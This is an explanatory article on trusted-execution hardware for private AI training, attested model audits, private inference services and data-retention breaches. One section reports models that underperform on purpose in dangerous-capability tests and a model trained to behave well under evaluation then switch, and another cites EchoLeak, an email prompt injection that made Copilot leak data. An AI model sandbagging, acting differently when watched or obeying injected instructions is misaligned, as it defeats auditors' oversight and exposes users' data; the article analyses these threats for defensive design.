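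Google now trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, this way. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the access policy contains the complete Python training program, and phones check that the policy is in a public transparency log before they upload anything. If a training run releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206, the program can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier, because repeating older rounds would release a second noisy version of the same result.

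Outside reviewers don't have to read all the code. A developer can keep a step secret if it processes each user's data separately and public code then limits each user's influence and adds noise. Whatever the secret step does, the result still meets the privacy guarantee, though the step could leak data through side channels. The three hospitals could do the same to shorten their code review.

Google still calls this federated learning, but the phones upload their encrypted training data instead of updates, so it belongs in the first column of the earlier comparison. The change made training easier. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. Having all the data in advance also lets the program spread out each device's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each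 device took part at most three times, compared with eight under the old system, so the same privacy guarantee needed less noise.

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model matched the old one on typing speed and on how often users corrected its suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report a privacy budget three times smaller, 0.215 instead of 0.641, in a unit called zCDP, usually written ρ. A standard conversion is

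ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻⁸, this gives an ε of about 4.2 for the new model and 7.5 for the old one, so the new model improves ε by less than a factor of two.

So far Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way, on CPUs. Larger models will probably need confidential GPUs. The design also does not claim to protect against side channels or physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues left out physical attacks because they require great sophistication, but that reasoning is harder to defend now that DDRop needs only $159 of parts. Users who distrust Google get less protection if Google also houses the servers.

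### Results from banks and hospitals

Gboard is a better test of pooled training in TEEs than the published examples from finance and medicine, each of which lacks something important. The largest in finance comes from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Google Cloud describes a design in which banks train locally and a TEE hosts the aggregator. Finextra's *Swift and top banks test use of AI and data sharing* reports that 13 banks took part in the trials. Broker News' *Swift and ANZ collaborate on AI fraud detection initiative* reports that the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. However, the ten million transactions were synthetic, so the trials did not test the model against real criminals, who change their methods once a bank starts catching them.

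*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a pilot in which three hospitals trained a model on real patients' data to predict readmissions. The model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for a model trained at one hospital. The project used its secure enclave for running models, not for this training. A gain of 0.02 may not justify the legal and technical work of a joint project, so hospitals should estimate the gain on a small sample before they build one.

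*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) finds that most federated learning frameworks are still proofs of concept and lack enforceable rules on who may join and what they may run. Banks may produce stronger evidence sooner. In November 2026, five banks in Singapore began pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Their detection rates would be more informative than Swift's if the banks published them with an account of how they protect the data.

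## Producing evidence about a model that outsiders can check

People who will never see a model or its test data may still need evidence about them. Suppose the model company advertises that its detector finds at least 90% of tumours, and the hospital wants an independent auditor to confirm this using 500 unpublished scans that the auditor holds. The company can spoil the test by training the model on the scans if it gets them, and the auditor can copy the product if it gets the model's weights. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the protection of both secrets "mutual privacy".

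The hash of the weights identifies the model. The company can then claim that the model got a certain score on a certain test, or that a certain program trained it on certain data. Zero-knowledge proofs can support such claims without a trusted chip, but they take far more computation, so the systems below use trusted hardware.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure in which every stage runs in a fresh TEE that starts from a public software image. The company and the auditor check the TEE's attestation report before sending the TEE their secrets.

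1. Prepare the model. If the model is too big for the TEE, the company sends the weights to a first TEE, which compresses them to less precise numbers. It hashes both versions and signs a statement that the small one came from the large one.
2. Run the audit. The company sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test questions and the scoring program, which it has agreed with a regulator. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases only one overall result.
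3. Sign the record. The TEE signs a record that links the model, the scoring program, the questions and the result, and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. Serve users. A new TEE downloads the record and includes it in its own attestation report. When the company loads the weights, the TEE hashes them and shuts down if the hash is not the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

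Leaving any item out of the record in step 3 would allow someone to cheat.

| Missing item | What someone could do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Test a careful model and serve a cheaper one |
| Hash of the scoring program | Count vague answers as correct |
| Hash of the questions | Use an easier set |
| Result | Publish a different score |

Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing function and omits the result, which their text includes, so a builder should not copy the pseudocode literally.

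The company also needs protection from the auditor, who could write the secret scoring program to leak the model's weights. Releasing only a score limits this. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so one run can leak at most about nine bits, whereas the weights contain billions. The same limit applies if the company builds a model that gets certain answers wrong so that the score reveals something about the questions. Each run can leak more, so the parties should agree on a maximum number of runs.

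Outsiders can check the signature but can't see the secret test. If the test consists of 500 unseen scans, for example, a hospital given only their hash can't tell which test it belongs to until the auditor or the regulator confirms it.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4-bit numbers, in AWS Nitro Enclaves. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on CPUs without an enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

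| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

They conclude that an audit in the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as on a GPU, but their own prices give a much higher figure:

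- enclave against GPU: 5.80 / 0.12 = 48.3
- CPU without an enclave against GPU: 2.61 / 0.12 = 21.75

The reported 21.7 therefore leaves out the cost of the enclave, which multiplies the price by a further 2.2.

Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU. On four cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10%. The price per token doubled because the enclave required renting a larger machine and could use only half of that machine's cores.

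The enclave had no clear effect on the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can explain the differences between the three CPU runs. The GPU run's higher accuracy is harder to explain by chance, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to more precise numbers and a longer context. That difference is a problem for the preparation step, which is meant to let a company audit the compressed model and serve the full one. The signed statement shows how the company made the compressed model, but not that the two models behave alike. A dishonest developer could try to train a model that behaves well only after compression.

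A confidential GPU makes compression unnecessary for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran a general-knowledge test on that model in an Intel TDX machine with an H100. The test took 7.93 minutes with all the hashing and signing, compared with 7.73 minutes in the same TEE without them. When the program read the questions from an untrusted disk and hashed each one as it went, the time rose to 8.78 minutes.

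### The first test of a commercial model

Until 2026, developers and auditors had tried the idea only on material that wasn't secret. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested it with GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which develops PySyft, the open-source software used in the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still listed confidential evaluations at scale as a research priority.

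In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Its partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and acknowledges as a weakness that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were keeping their questions from. An independent verifier would reduce their reliance on Google.

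The test also required Google's model to run using only components from open-source libraries. The largest models will need clusters of confidential machines. The project plans to try these next, along with ways to hide a model's internal design. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

### Evidence about training

A training record links the hashes of the data, program and settings to the hash of the finished weights. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such records in SGX enclaves. One enclave computes statistics about a dataset, such as the share of women in it. Others train a model, measure its accuracy and fairness, or run it for users. Every record identifies the model or dataset by its hash, so a customer can link the records and conclude that an answer came from a model with a known score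 and known training data. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time, although the largest model tested had fewer than 15 million parameters.

Large datasets need a different method because they don't fit in the TEE's memory. The training program reads records in random order from an untrusted disk. If it hashed the whole file in advance, the operator could swap records afterwards. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who include some of Laminator's designers, hash each record together with its position as the program reads it. They multiply these hashes, so the result doesn't depend on the order of reading.

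Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 30 and 7, and the program multiplies them and keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The product is 2,520, so the remainder is 96, regardless of the order of the records. If the operator replaces the last record with one whose hash is 8, the product becomes 2,880 and the remainder becomes 52. The real system divides by a 2,048-bit prime number.

This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. It added roughly 2% or less to the time for fine-tuning language models, where each record requires a lot of computation. But a job that only computed statistics about a text collection took 74% longer, 577 minutes instead of 332. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this increase as 42.5% because they divide by the longer time.

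AICert, a project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, uses a server's TPM security chip instead of a TEE to record which software started, and then links the fine-tuning data and procedure to the resulting weights (Aguirre and Millet, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, 2024). This works with ordinary GPUs, but a TPM doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so it can't keep the data or weights from the operator. The prototype accepted only public data, ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and had no outside audit.

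Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no back doors, but they admit that the project hasn't addressed how to detect poisoned data, which undercuts that claim. A fine-tuning record also doesn't cover the starting model's history, and that model may already have learned the auditor's questions.

### Location and energy use

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), a system from Nokia Bell Labs, produces signed certificates that include where a model was trained and how much electricity the training used, which nobody can find out from the finished weights. An SGX enclave controls a confidential VM with an H100, and the VM runs a public program on a private model, dataset or piece of software. The certificate contains hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The enclave signs the certificate with a key tied to the enclave's attestation report,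 so people can check the certificate after the enclave has shut down.

Certifying a benchmark score for a model with 135 million parameters took 65 minutes and used about 119 watt-hours. Akkus and Rimac don't report how long the same run takes without protection, so the overhead is unknown.

The signature can't make a poor measurement accurate. A VM usually can't read the server's power sensors, so the energy figure is an estimate based partly on hardware specifications. The evidence of location comes from the cloud company's statement, internet address databases and the time messages take to reach computers in known locations. A dishonest cloud company could distort those times by sending the traffic through another machine. A regulator should treat both the energy figure and the reported location as supporting evidence.

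### Evidence about single answers

For a single answer, producing the evidence can take longer than producing the answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues took 43 seconds to produce one signed answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15 seconds unsigned, mainly because they had to hash the 15 GB model. In a session of 50 prompts they hashed it only once, and signing increased the total time by 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds.

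Signing is slow too if the hardware produces a new attestation report for every answer, since each report took about 30 milliseconds in Laminator. It is faster for the hardware to attest to a signing key once and for software to sign each answer with that key. The Laminator paper reports the remaining overhead as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the times in the same table show 17% to 117%. For the smallest model, hashing and signing added 0.88 milliseconds to a 0.75-millisecond computation.

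A developer can also provide evidence of a safety measure. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for guardrails, programs that screen what an AI agent reads, does or writes. The developer loads a private agent into a public program that contains the guardrail. The TEE measures the public program and signs a hash of the prompt and response.

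In AWS Nitro Enclaves, screening and answering took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 instead of $0.0104) because the whole system had to fit in the enclave's memory. In one test, the screening model, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service that the TEE didn't measure. The proof therefore showed that the program had requested a check, but not which model had performed it.

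| System | What it signs | Reported cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Model, test and score, then each answer | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens on a CPU | Anyone who trusts AWS and whoever vouches for the test |
| Laminator | Dataset statistics, training, test scores and answers | Up to 0.35% extra for training and accuracy tests; at least 17% for single answers | Anyone who trusts Intel and has a list of approved enclaves |
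| CACTEE | Program, inputs, outputs, location and energy use | 2.5 minutes to 3 hours per certificate | Anyone who trusts the hardware makers and has checked the public code |
| AICert | Software, data, procedure and fine-tuned weights | Not reported | Anyone who trusts the TPM; checking the data requires a copy |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Guardrail program, prompt and response | 25–38% more time, 18.5 times the hourly price | Any user who trusts AWS, offline in 5 milliseconds |

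### From a signed score to a safe model

A signed score shows that a test took place, but the test may be too small or cover the wrong things. A model that complies with 0.6% of harmful requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing all 500 in a test, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, it would comply with 600 of every 100,000 harmful requests from users. The real rate could be higher if users' requests differ from the auditor's, and outsiders can't judge whether they do when the test questions are secret.

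A model's score may also understate its abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, a low score is reassuring, so a developer may benefit from a model that underperforms on purpose. Schnabl and colleagues name this among the problems with current audits, but their protocol can't detect it, because the model, the test and the score are all genuine. Honest testers can underestimate a model too. In the same study's GPU test, Llama scored 58.9% on general knowledge with no worked examples, whereas Meta reported 66.7% with five. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities therefore needs to try several kinds of prompt, and preferably to fine-tune the model inside the TEE.

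A model that behaves well during a test may not do so later. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to behave well under evaluation and switch to unwanted behaviour afterwards. The switch doesn't change the weights, so their hash stays the same. The audit record should also cover the system prompt and tools, which are not included in the hash of the weights.

A signed proof that a guardrail ran doesn't show whether it judged the content correctly. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% would get through with a valid proof. A malicious developer can get more through by testing attacks on the public guardrail until one works. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

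The developer can also publish only its most favourable record, as in the earlier example of 20 test runs. *Attestable Audit*, the separate proposal for checking private source code, therefore recommends that anyone relying on a record specify the audit settings. If the chip maker revokes the firmware version that produced a record, the hospital should also stop accepting that record until the company repeats the audit on a repaired machine.

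### One maker's hardware or several

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people can choose which one to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also puts the weights and questions in more places. If each of three TEEs has an independent 10% chance of being broken, there is a 0.1% chance that all three are broken, which would be needed to fake matching results, but about a 27% chance that at least one is broken, which could expose the weights and questions.

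- Forging all three records requires breaking all three TEEs: 0.1³ = 0.1%.
- Stealing the secrets requires breaking any one of them: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

The hospital gets the full benefit only if it requires three matching records, because if it accepts any single valid record, a forger has to break only one TEE. The parties should agree beforehand how closely the scores must match, since different hardware can round differently. The assumption that the TEEs fail independently is also too generous, since TEE.fail and DDRop each work against both Intel and AMD.

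Who hosts the machines also matters. A company that hosts its own audit could extract a signing key with a memory-bus device and forge the record, while an auditor that hosts it could try to steal the weights. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result.

Auditing a model on TEEs from several makers makes most sense when its weights are already public, because if the audit questions leak, the auditor can write new ones. A company can't make leaked weights secret again, so it should run the audit of a private model on one well-guarded machine at a neutral host.

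## Serving users from machines they cannot inspect

After an audit, the model company still has to run its model for customers, most of whom will never see the servers. Those servers hold two kinds of secrets: the company's weights, and the users' prompts and the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting each as a separate goal, because a design can protect either without the other.

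A chat service that runs a public model has no weights to hide, so its TEE only has to protect the prompts. When a company installs a private model on a customer's own server, the customer already controls the prompts, and the TEE instead has to keep the weights from the customer. The hardware can be the same in both cases, but reviewers check whether the program could copy the users' prompts in the first case and the model owner's weights in the second.

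Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this review optional for prompts and mandatory for weights. Users who can't check the program have to trust the model owner as well as the hardware. The weights also need protection from people who try to reconstruct the model by querying it. A TEE doesn't prevent that, because it returns the model's answers to whoever sent the queries.

The requirements are stricter for models whose theft would be dangerous. RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to stop attackers up to the most capable states. At those levels, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must be created and kept inside it, and auditors must approve the program in advance. TEE.fail and DDRop showed that current server TEEs don't meet the requirement to resist physical attacks.

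### Lending a model to an untrusted borrower

Weights are hardest to protect when the adversary owns the machine. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration, built with Mithril Security, in which a custodian lends a model to a borrower who runs it on the borrower's own servers. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, receive reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does, and be able to switch the model off.

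The demonstration ran in an Intel SGX enclave on ordinary processors, and its code is public. The institute acknowledges that the demonstration was too slow for real use and that some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. It also suggests that a country like the United States could one day lend models to its allies this way.

To give the custodian an off-switch, a builder should make the enclave stop unless the custodian renews its permit. If the enclave ran until it received a stop message, the borrower, who controls the network, could keep it running by unplugging the cable. If each permit covers 10,000 answers, the borrower can get at most 10,000 more from each running enclave once the custodian stops renewing. Restarting an enclave doesn't get around this limit if it has to ask the custodian for the key to the weights every time it starts.

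Physical attacks are a bigger problem. The borrower can spend months with a memory-bus device in its own building, and once it has copied the weights, the off-switch is useless. An ally might decide against trying because it would lose access to all future models. If the custodian can't count on that, it should keep the model on its own servers and let the borrower send prompts to it.

### One request through a private service

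In that case, the prompts need protection. The private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil follow a similar pattern, according to Gloria Z. Suppose someone uses a phone to ask such a service about a medical symptom. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. Hidden routing: the phone sends the request through a relay run by another company. The relay learns the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The service receives the request without the address.
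2. Report check: the phone obtains the server's attestation report and looks up its measurement in a transparency log.
3. Encrypted session: the phone agrees on a key with the TEE it has just checked and encrypts the question with it.
4. Processing without storage: the program decrypts the question in protected memory and runs the model. It writes neither the question nor the answer to a disk or log.
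5. Deletion: the program returns the encrypted answer, then erases the session key and its working memory.

The service must also reject unauthorized users, which it can do without learning who its users are. Carroll of *Converge Digest* reports that Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses anonymous authentication for this. One standard method is the blind signature, in which the service signs a token without seeing it. In a toy version, all results are remainders after division by 33. The service signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the third.

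1. The phone picks the token 5 and the random number 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The service confirms that the account is valid and signs the 7. The result, 7⁷, leaves 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14. This is a valid signature on the token, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5.
4. Later, the phone sends 5 and 14 through the relay.

The service has only received 7 and 28 from this account. It can't connect them to 5 and 14, because a different random number would have turned any other token into the same 7.

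### Why a service must not recognise its users

A provider with one broken server can do great harm if it can choose whose requests go there. Suppose an attacker has extracted the secrets of one server out of 10,000. If the service recognises a particular journalist, it can send all her requests to that server. If it can't recognise her and picks servers at random, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing there. Over 1,000 requests, the chance that the attacker gets at least one is

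1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Even then, the attacker would have to find her request among those of strangers, and the requests carry no names unless the text contains one. Apple calls this property non-targetability.

It doesn't protect the public as a whole. If the service handles a billion requests a day, the broken server exposes 100,000 of them. The relay can also fail. The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's service in 2025 and found a timing leak in the relay that could, under some conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because so many people's traffic passes through the relay at once.

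### Apple, Meta and Google compared

Apple built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips and ran it only in its own data centres until June 2026, when Apple Security Research announced an expansion to Google Cloud. The servers there combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that Apple's requirements are unchanged, including stateless computation, which means the servers keep nothing from a request after answering it, and a ban on privileged access to running servers.

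The expansion changes who could attack the system. Apple publishes the software, but Google's staff can reach the memory modules, and devices attached to the memory bus have defeated TDX. Carroll reports that Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable inventory of the hardware and relies on several vendors' roots of trust. Like the ownership checks described earlier, an inventory doesn't exclude a listed server that a technician has tampered with.

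| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing for WhatsApp | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; on Google Cloud, Intel TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell and Google Titan | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA confidential GPUs | AMD-based TEEs and Google's TPUs |
| Published code | Software images, with source code for some parts | Hashes in a log that Cloudflare signs; outsiders could not rebuild the images as of April 2026 | A design paper |
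| Outside audits | Ernst & Young examined the controls over server provisioning | Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity | NCC Group found the relay leak and three flaws in the attestation code |
| What users can check | The phone checks the server's software against a public log; researchers can study the images | The app checks the report and the log | The phone checks the report |
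| Status in 2026 | In service, expanding to Google Cloud | In service, expanding to AI glasses | In service as of June |

The audits differed in scope. Trail of Bits looked for ways to attack WhatsApp's system and found gaps in its measurements. Ernst & Young's audit, published with Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), examined Apple's statements about how it manages the provisioning system. It covers a period that ended on April 30, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. According to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026), Apple also offers researchers up to $1 million for serious flaws, which gives outsiders a reason to keep looking after an audit ends.

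Meta has broadened its private AI features fastest. It launched private conversations with its assistant on WhatsApp in mid-2026 (Mazi, 2026, *Meta Introduces Incognito Chat*) and extended Private Processing to its AI glasses in September (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*). Sardar's team still lists Meta's service as vulnerable to relay attacks.

In all three services, the operator also writes the software that checks the report. A dishonest update to the phone or app could skip the check, and few users would notice. Independent developers sometimes write client software for smaller providers. The company teemoon, for example, makes an Android app for the private AI provider NEAR AI and has published a review of every server image NEAR AI has used since July, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

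### Tools, web search and abuse monitoring

A private service can expose a user's information when the model uses outside tools. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, places external storage, search systems and other tools outside the protected area or only partly inside it. If a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe after a kidney transplant, the model may send "painkiller kidney transplant" to a search engine. A relay can hide who asked, but the search engine still needs those words to run the search.

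Documents retrieved from outside can also contain instructions to the model. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data without the user doing anything. A TEE wouldn't have helped, because the approved program was carrying out the request. A builder can limit such leaks by putting the list of permitted tools in the measured configuration and having the app ask the user before sending anything out.

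Abuse monitoring is harder to reconcile with privacy. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI providers, notes that some providers don't train on customers' data but still keep it, for example to scan for abuse. Gloria Z argues that providers can prevent misuse without collecting chats by making the measured program pass every request through a safety filter. The filter can refuse a request inside the TEE without revealing it to anyone.

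The privacy of this arrangement depends on what the filter sends out. If a service handles a million chats a day and its filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 and forwards them to staff, the staff would read 1,000 innocent chats every day. If the filter only refuses requests, nobody reads the chats, but a malicious user can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. Banning that user requires recognising them, which the anonymous tokens are meant to prevent. A provider has to choose how much privacy and how much protection against misuse to give up, and it should publish that choice as part of the measured code.

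### Promised and attested deletion

Many providers offer a contractual promise of "zero data retention" instead of a TEE. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines this as not storing a customer's data for any period of time. Customers normally cannot check whether a provider keeps the promise.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published by the security company Dragos in November 2026, describes a test in which Moore's team planted bait in two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for Amazon's cloud. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use them, so when someone did, the team knew which prompt that person had read and which service had received it. The paper reports three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings.

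The test ran from July to November. None of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*. The news site anoni.net gives further details in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026):

- At one provider, the intruders took every request that the team had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours.
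- At the other two, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting.
- On a resale market where the cheapest seller gets each request, sellers could switch on logging and read customers' prompts. Some appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.
- A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as private.

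Anyone who copied the prompts but never tried the planted keys or addresses would have gone unnoticed, so the real number of leaks could be higher.

On November 22, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, each one provider's connection for one model, from its zero-retention list. Some of the removals were precautionary, so 125 isn't a count of proven violations. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. The company is adapting the Dragos method for regular use and requires validation before it restores an endpoint.

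Some failures involved no intruder. The AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security software had saved web addresses from prompts and opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. MiniMax found no other exposure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract forbidding it.

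Attested deletion instead relies on reviewers to confirm that the measured program has no way to save a prompt or send it elsewhere. This is still indirect evidence, since no report can prove that a copy doesn't exist, but it covers several cases where a contract has no effect.

| Threat | Zero-retention contract | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the provider's host software | Does not bind the intruder | Keeps the memory unreadable while the hardware protection holds |
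| The provider's own software saves prompts | Gives the customer a claim, if the customer finds out | Excludes software outside the TEE; reviewers can look for such code inside |
| A reseller reads requests on the way | Binds only companies that agreed to it | Leaves only ciphertext, if the customer encrypts for the TEE |
| An intruder exploits a bug in the program inside the TEE | Does not bind the intruder | No protection |

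The provider also has to turn the protection on. Phala runs all its models in TEEs, yet Miller reports that it was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. A customer's verifier should reject a server in that mode if the measurement covers the setting.

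NEAR AI had the problem in the table's last row. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an intruder ran code through a flaw in the serving program SGLang and could have read requests on one server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. Miller traces the attack to an administrator function for which NEAR AI had never set a password. A second bug let outsiders reach that function. The reviewers at teemoon had noted the missing password in August, but not the other steps that made the attack possible.

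Miller knows of only one professional audit in this group of smaller services, a 2025 review of dstack, the toolkit that NEAR AI and Phala build on. Volunteers do much of the checking and can miss serious flaws. At Venice, a service that resells private models, the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this flaw.

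Mathematical proof could replace part of this manual review. Kang's team proved that a program compiled from llama2.c, a small program for running Llama 2 models, can't create or change files and can send its output only to one designated channel. The proof holds for any weights in the format of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Commercial serving programs are much larger and work with GPUs, so proofs of this kind don't yet cover them. A customer choosing a provider today should ask for both a TEE and a contract, because the contract gives the provider a reason to keep the TEE on.

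### Private messages and AI features

TEEs face an even higher standard in messaging apps, where users may already have the stronger protection of end-to-end encryption. Only the phones in a conversation hold the keys, so the company's servers carry messages they can't decrypt. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that this gives users mathematical guarantees against the company. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. The conflict arises when a feature needs a company server, because messages then leave the phones, the only places where anyone was supposed to be able to read them.

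The attacks on TEEs support their position. An attacker who defeats a server's TEE can read the plaintext, whereas one who takes over a server that only carries encrypted messages gets ciphertext. Researchers have recovered prompts from TDX machines by observing only memory accesses. The company that users want to exclude may also own the building that houses the server and write the app that checks the attestation report.

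The providers' best reply is that the model is one more participant in the conversation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare a private AI service to an end-to-end encrypted channel between the user and the model. Portnoy and Klosowski themselves accept that nobody can guarantee what happens to a message after it reaches a phone. People can already paste a long chat into an ordinary chatbot for a summary, and a TEE is a clear improvement on that because the ordinary chatbot's operator can read everything.

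The reply is convincing for the person who asks for the summary, but the others in the chat haven't chosen the extra participant. In a group of ten where each member has a 20% chance of using the feature, the chance that at least one sends the conversation to the server is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A messaging company should therefore leave such features off by default, let any member block them for the whole chat, and not describe them as end-to-end encrypted.
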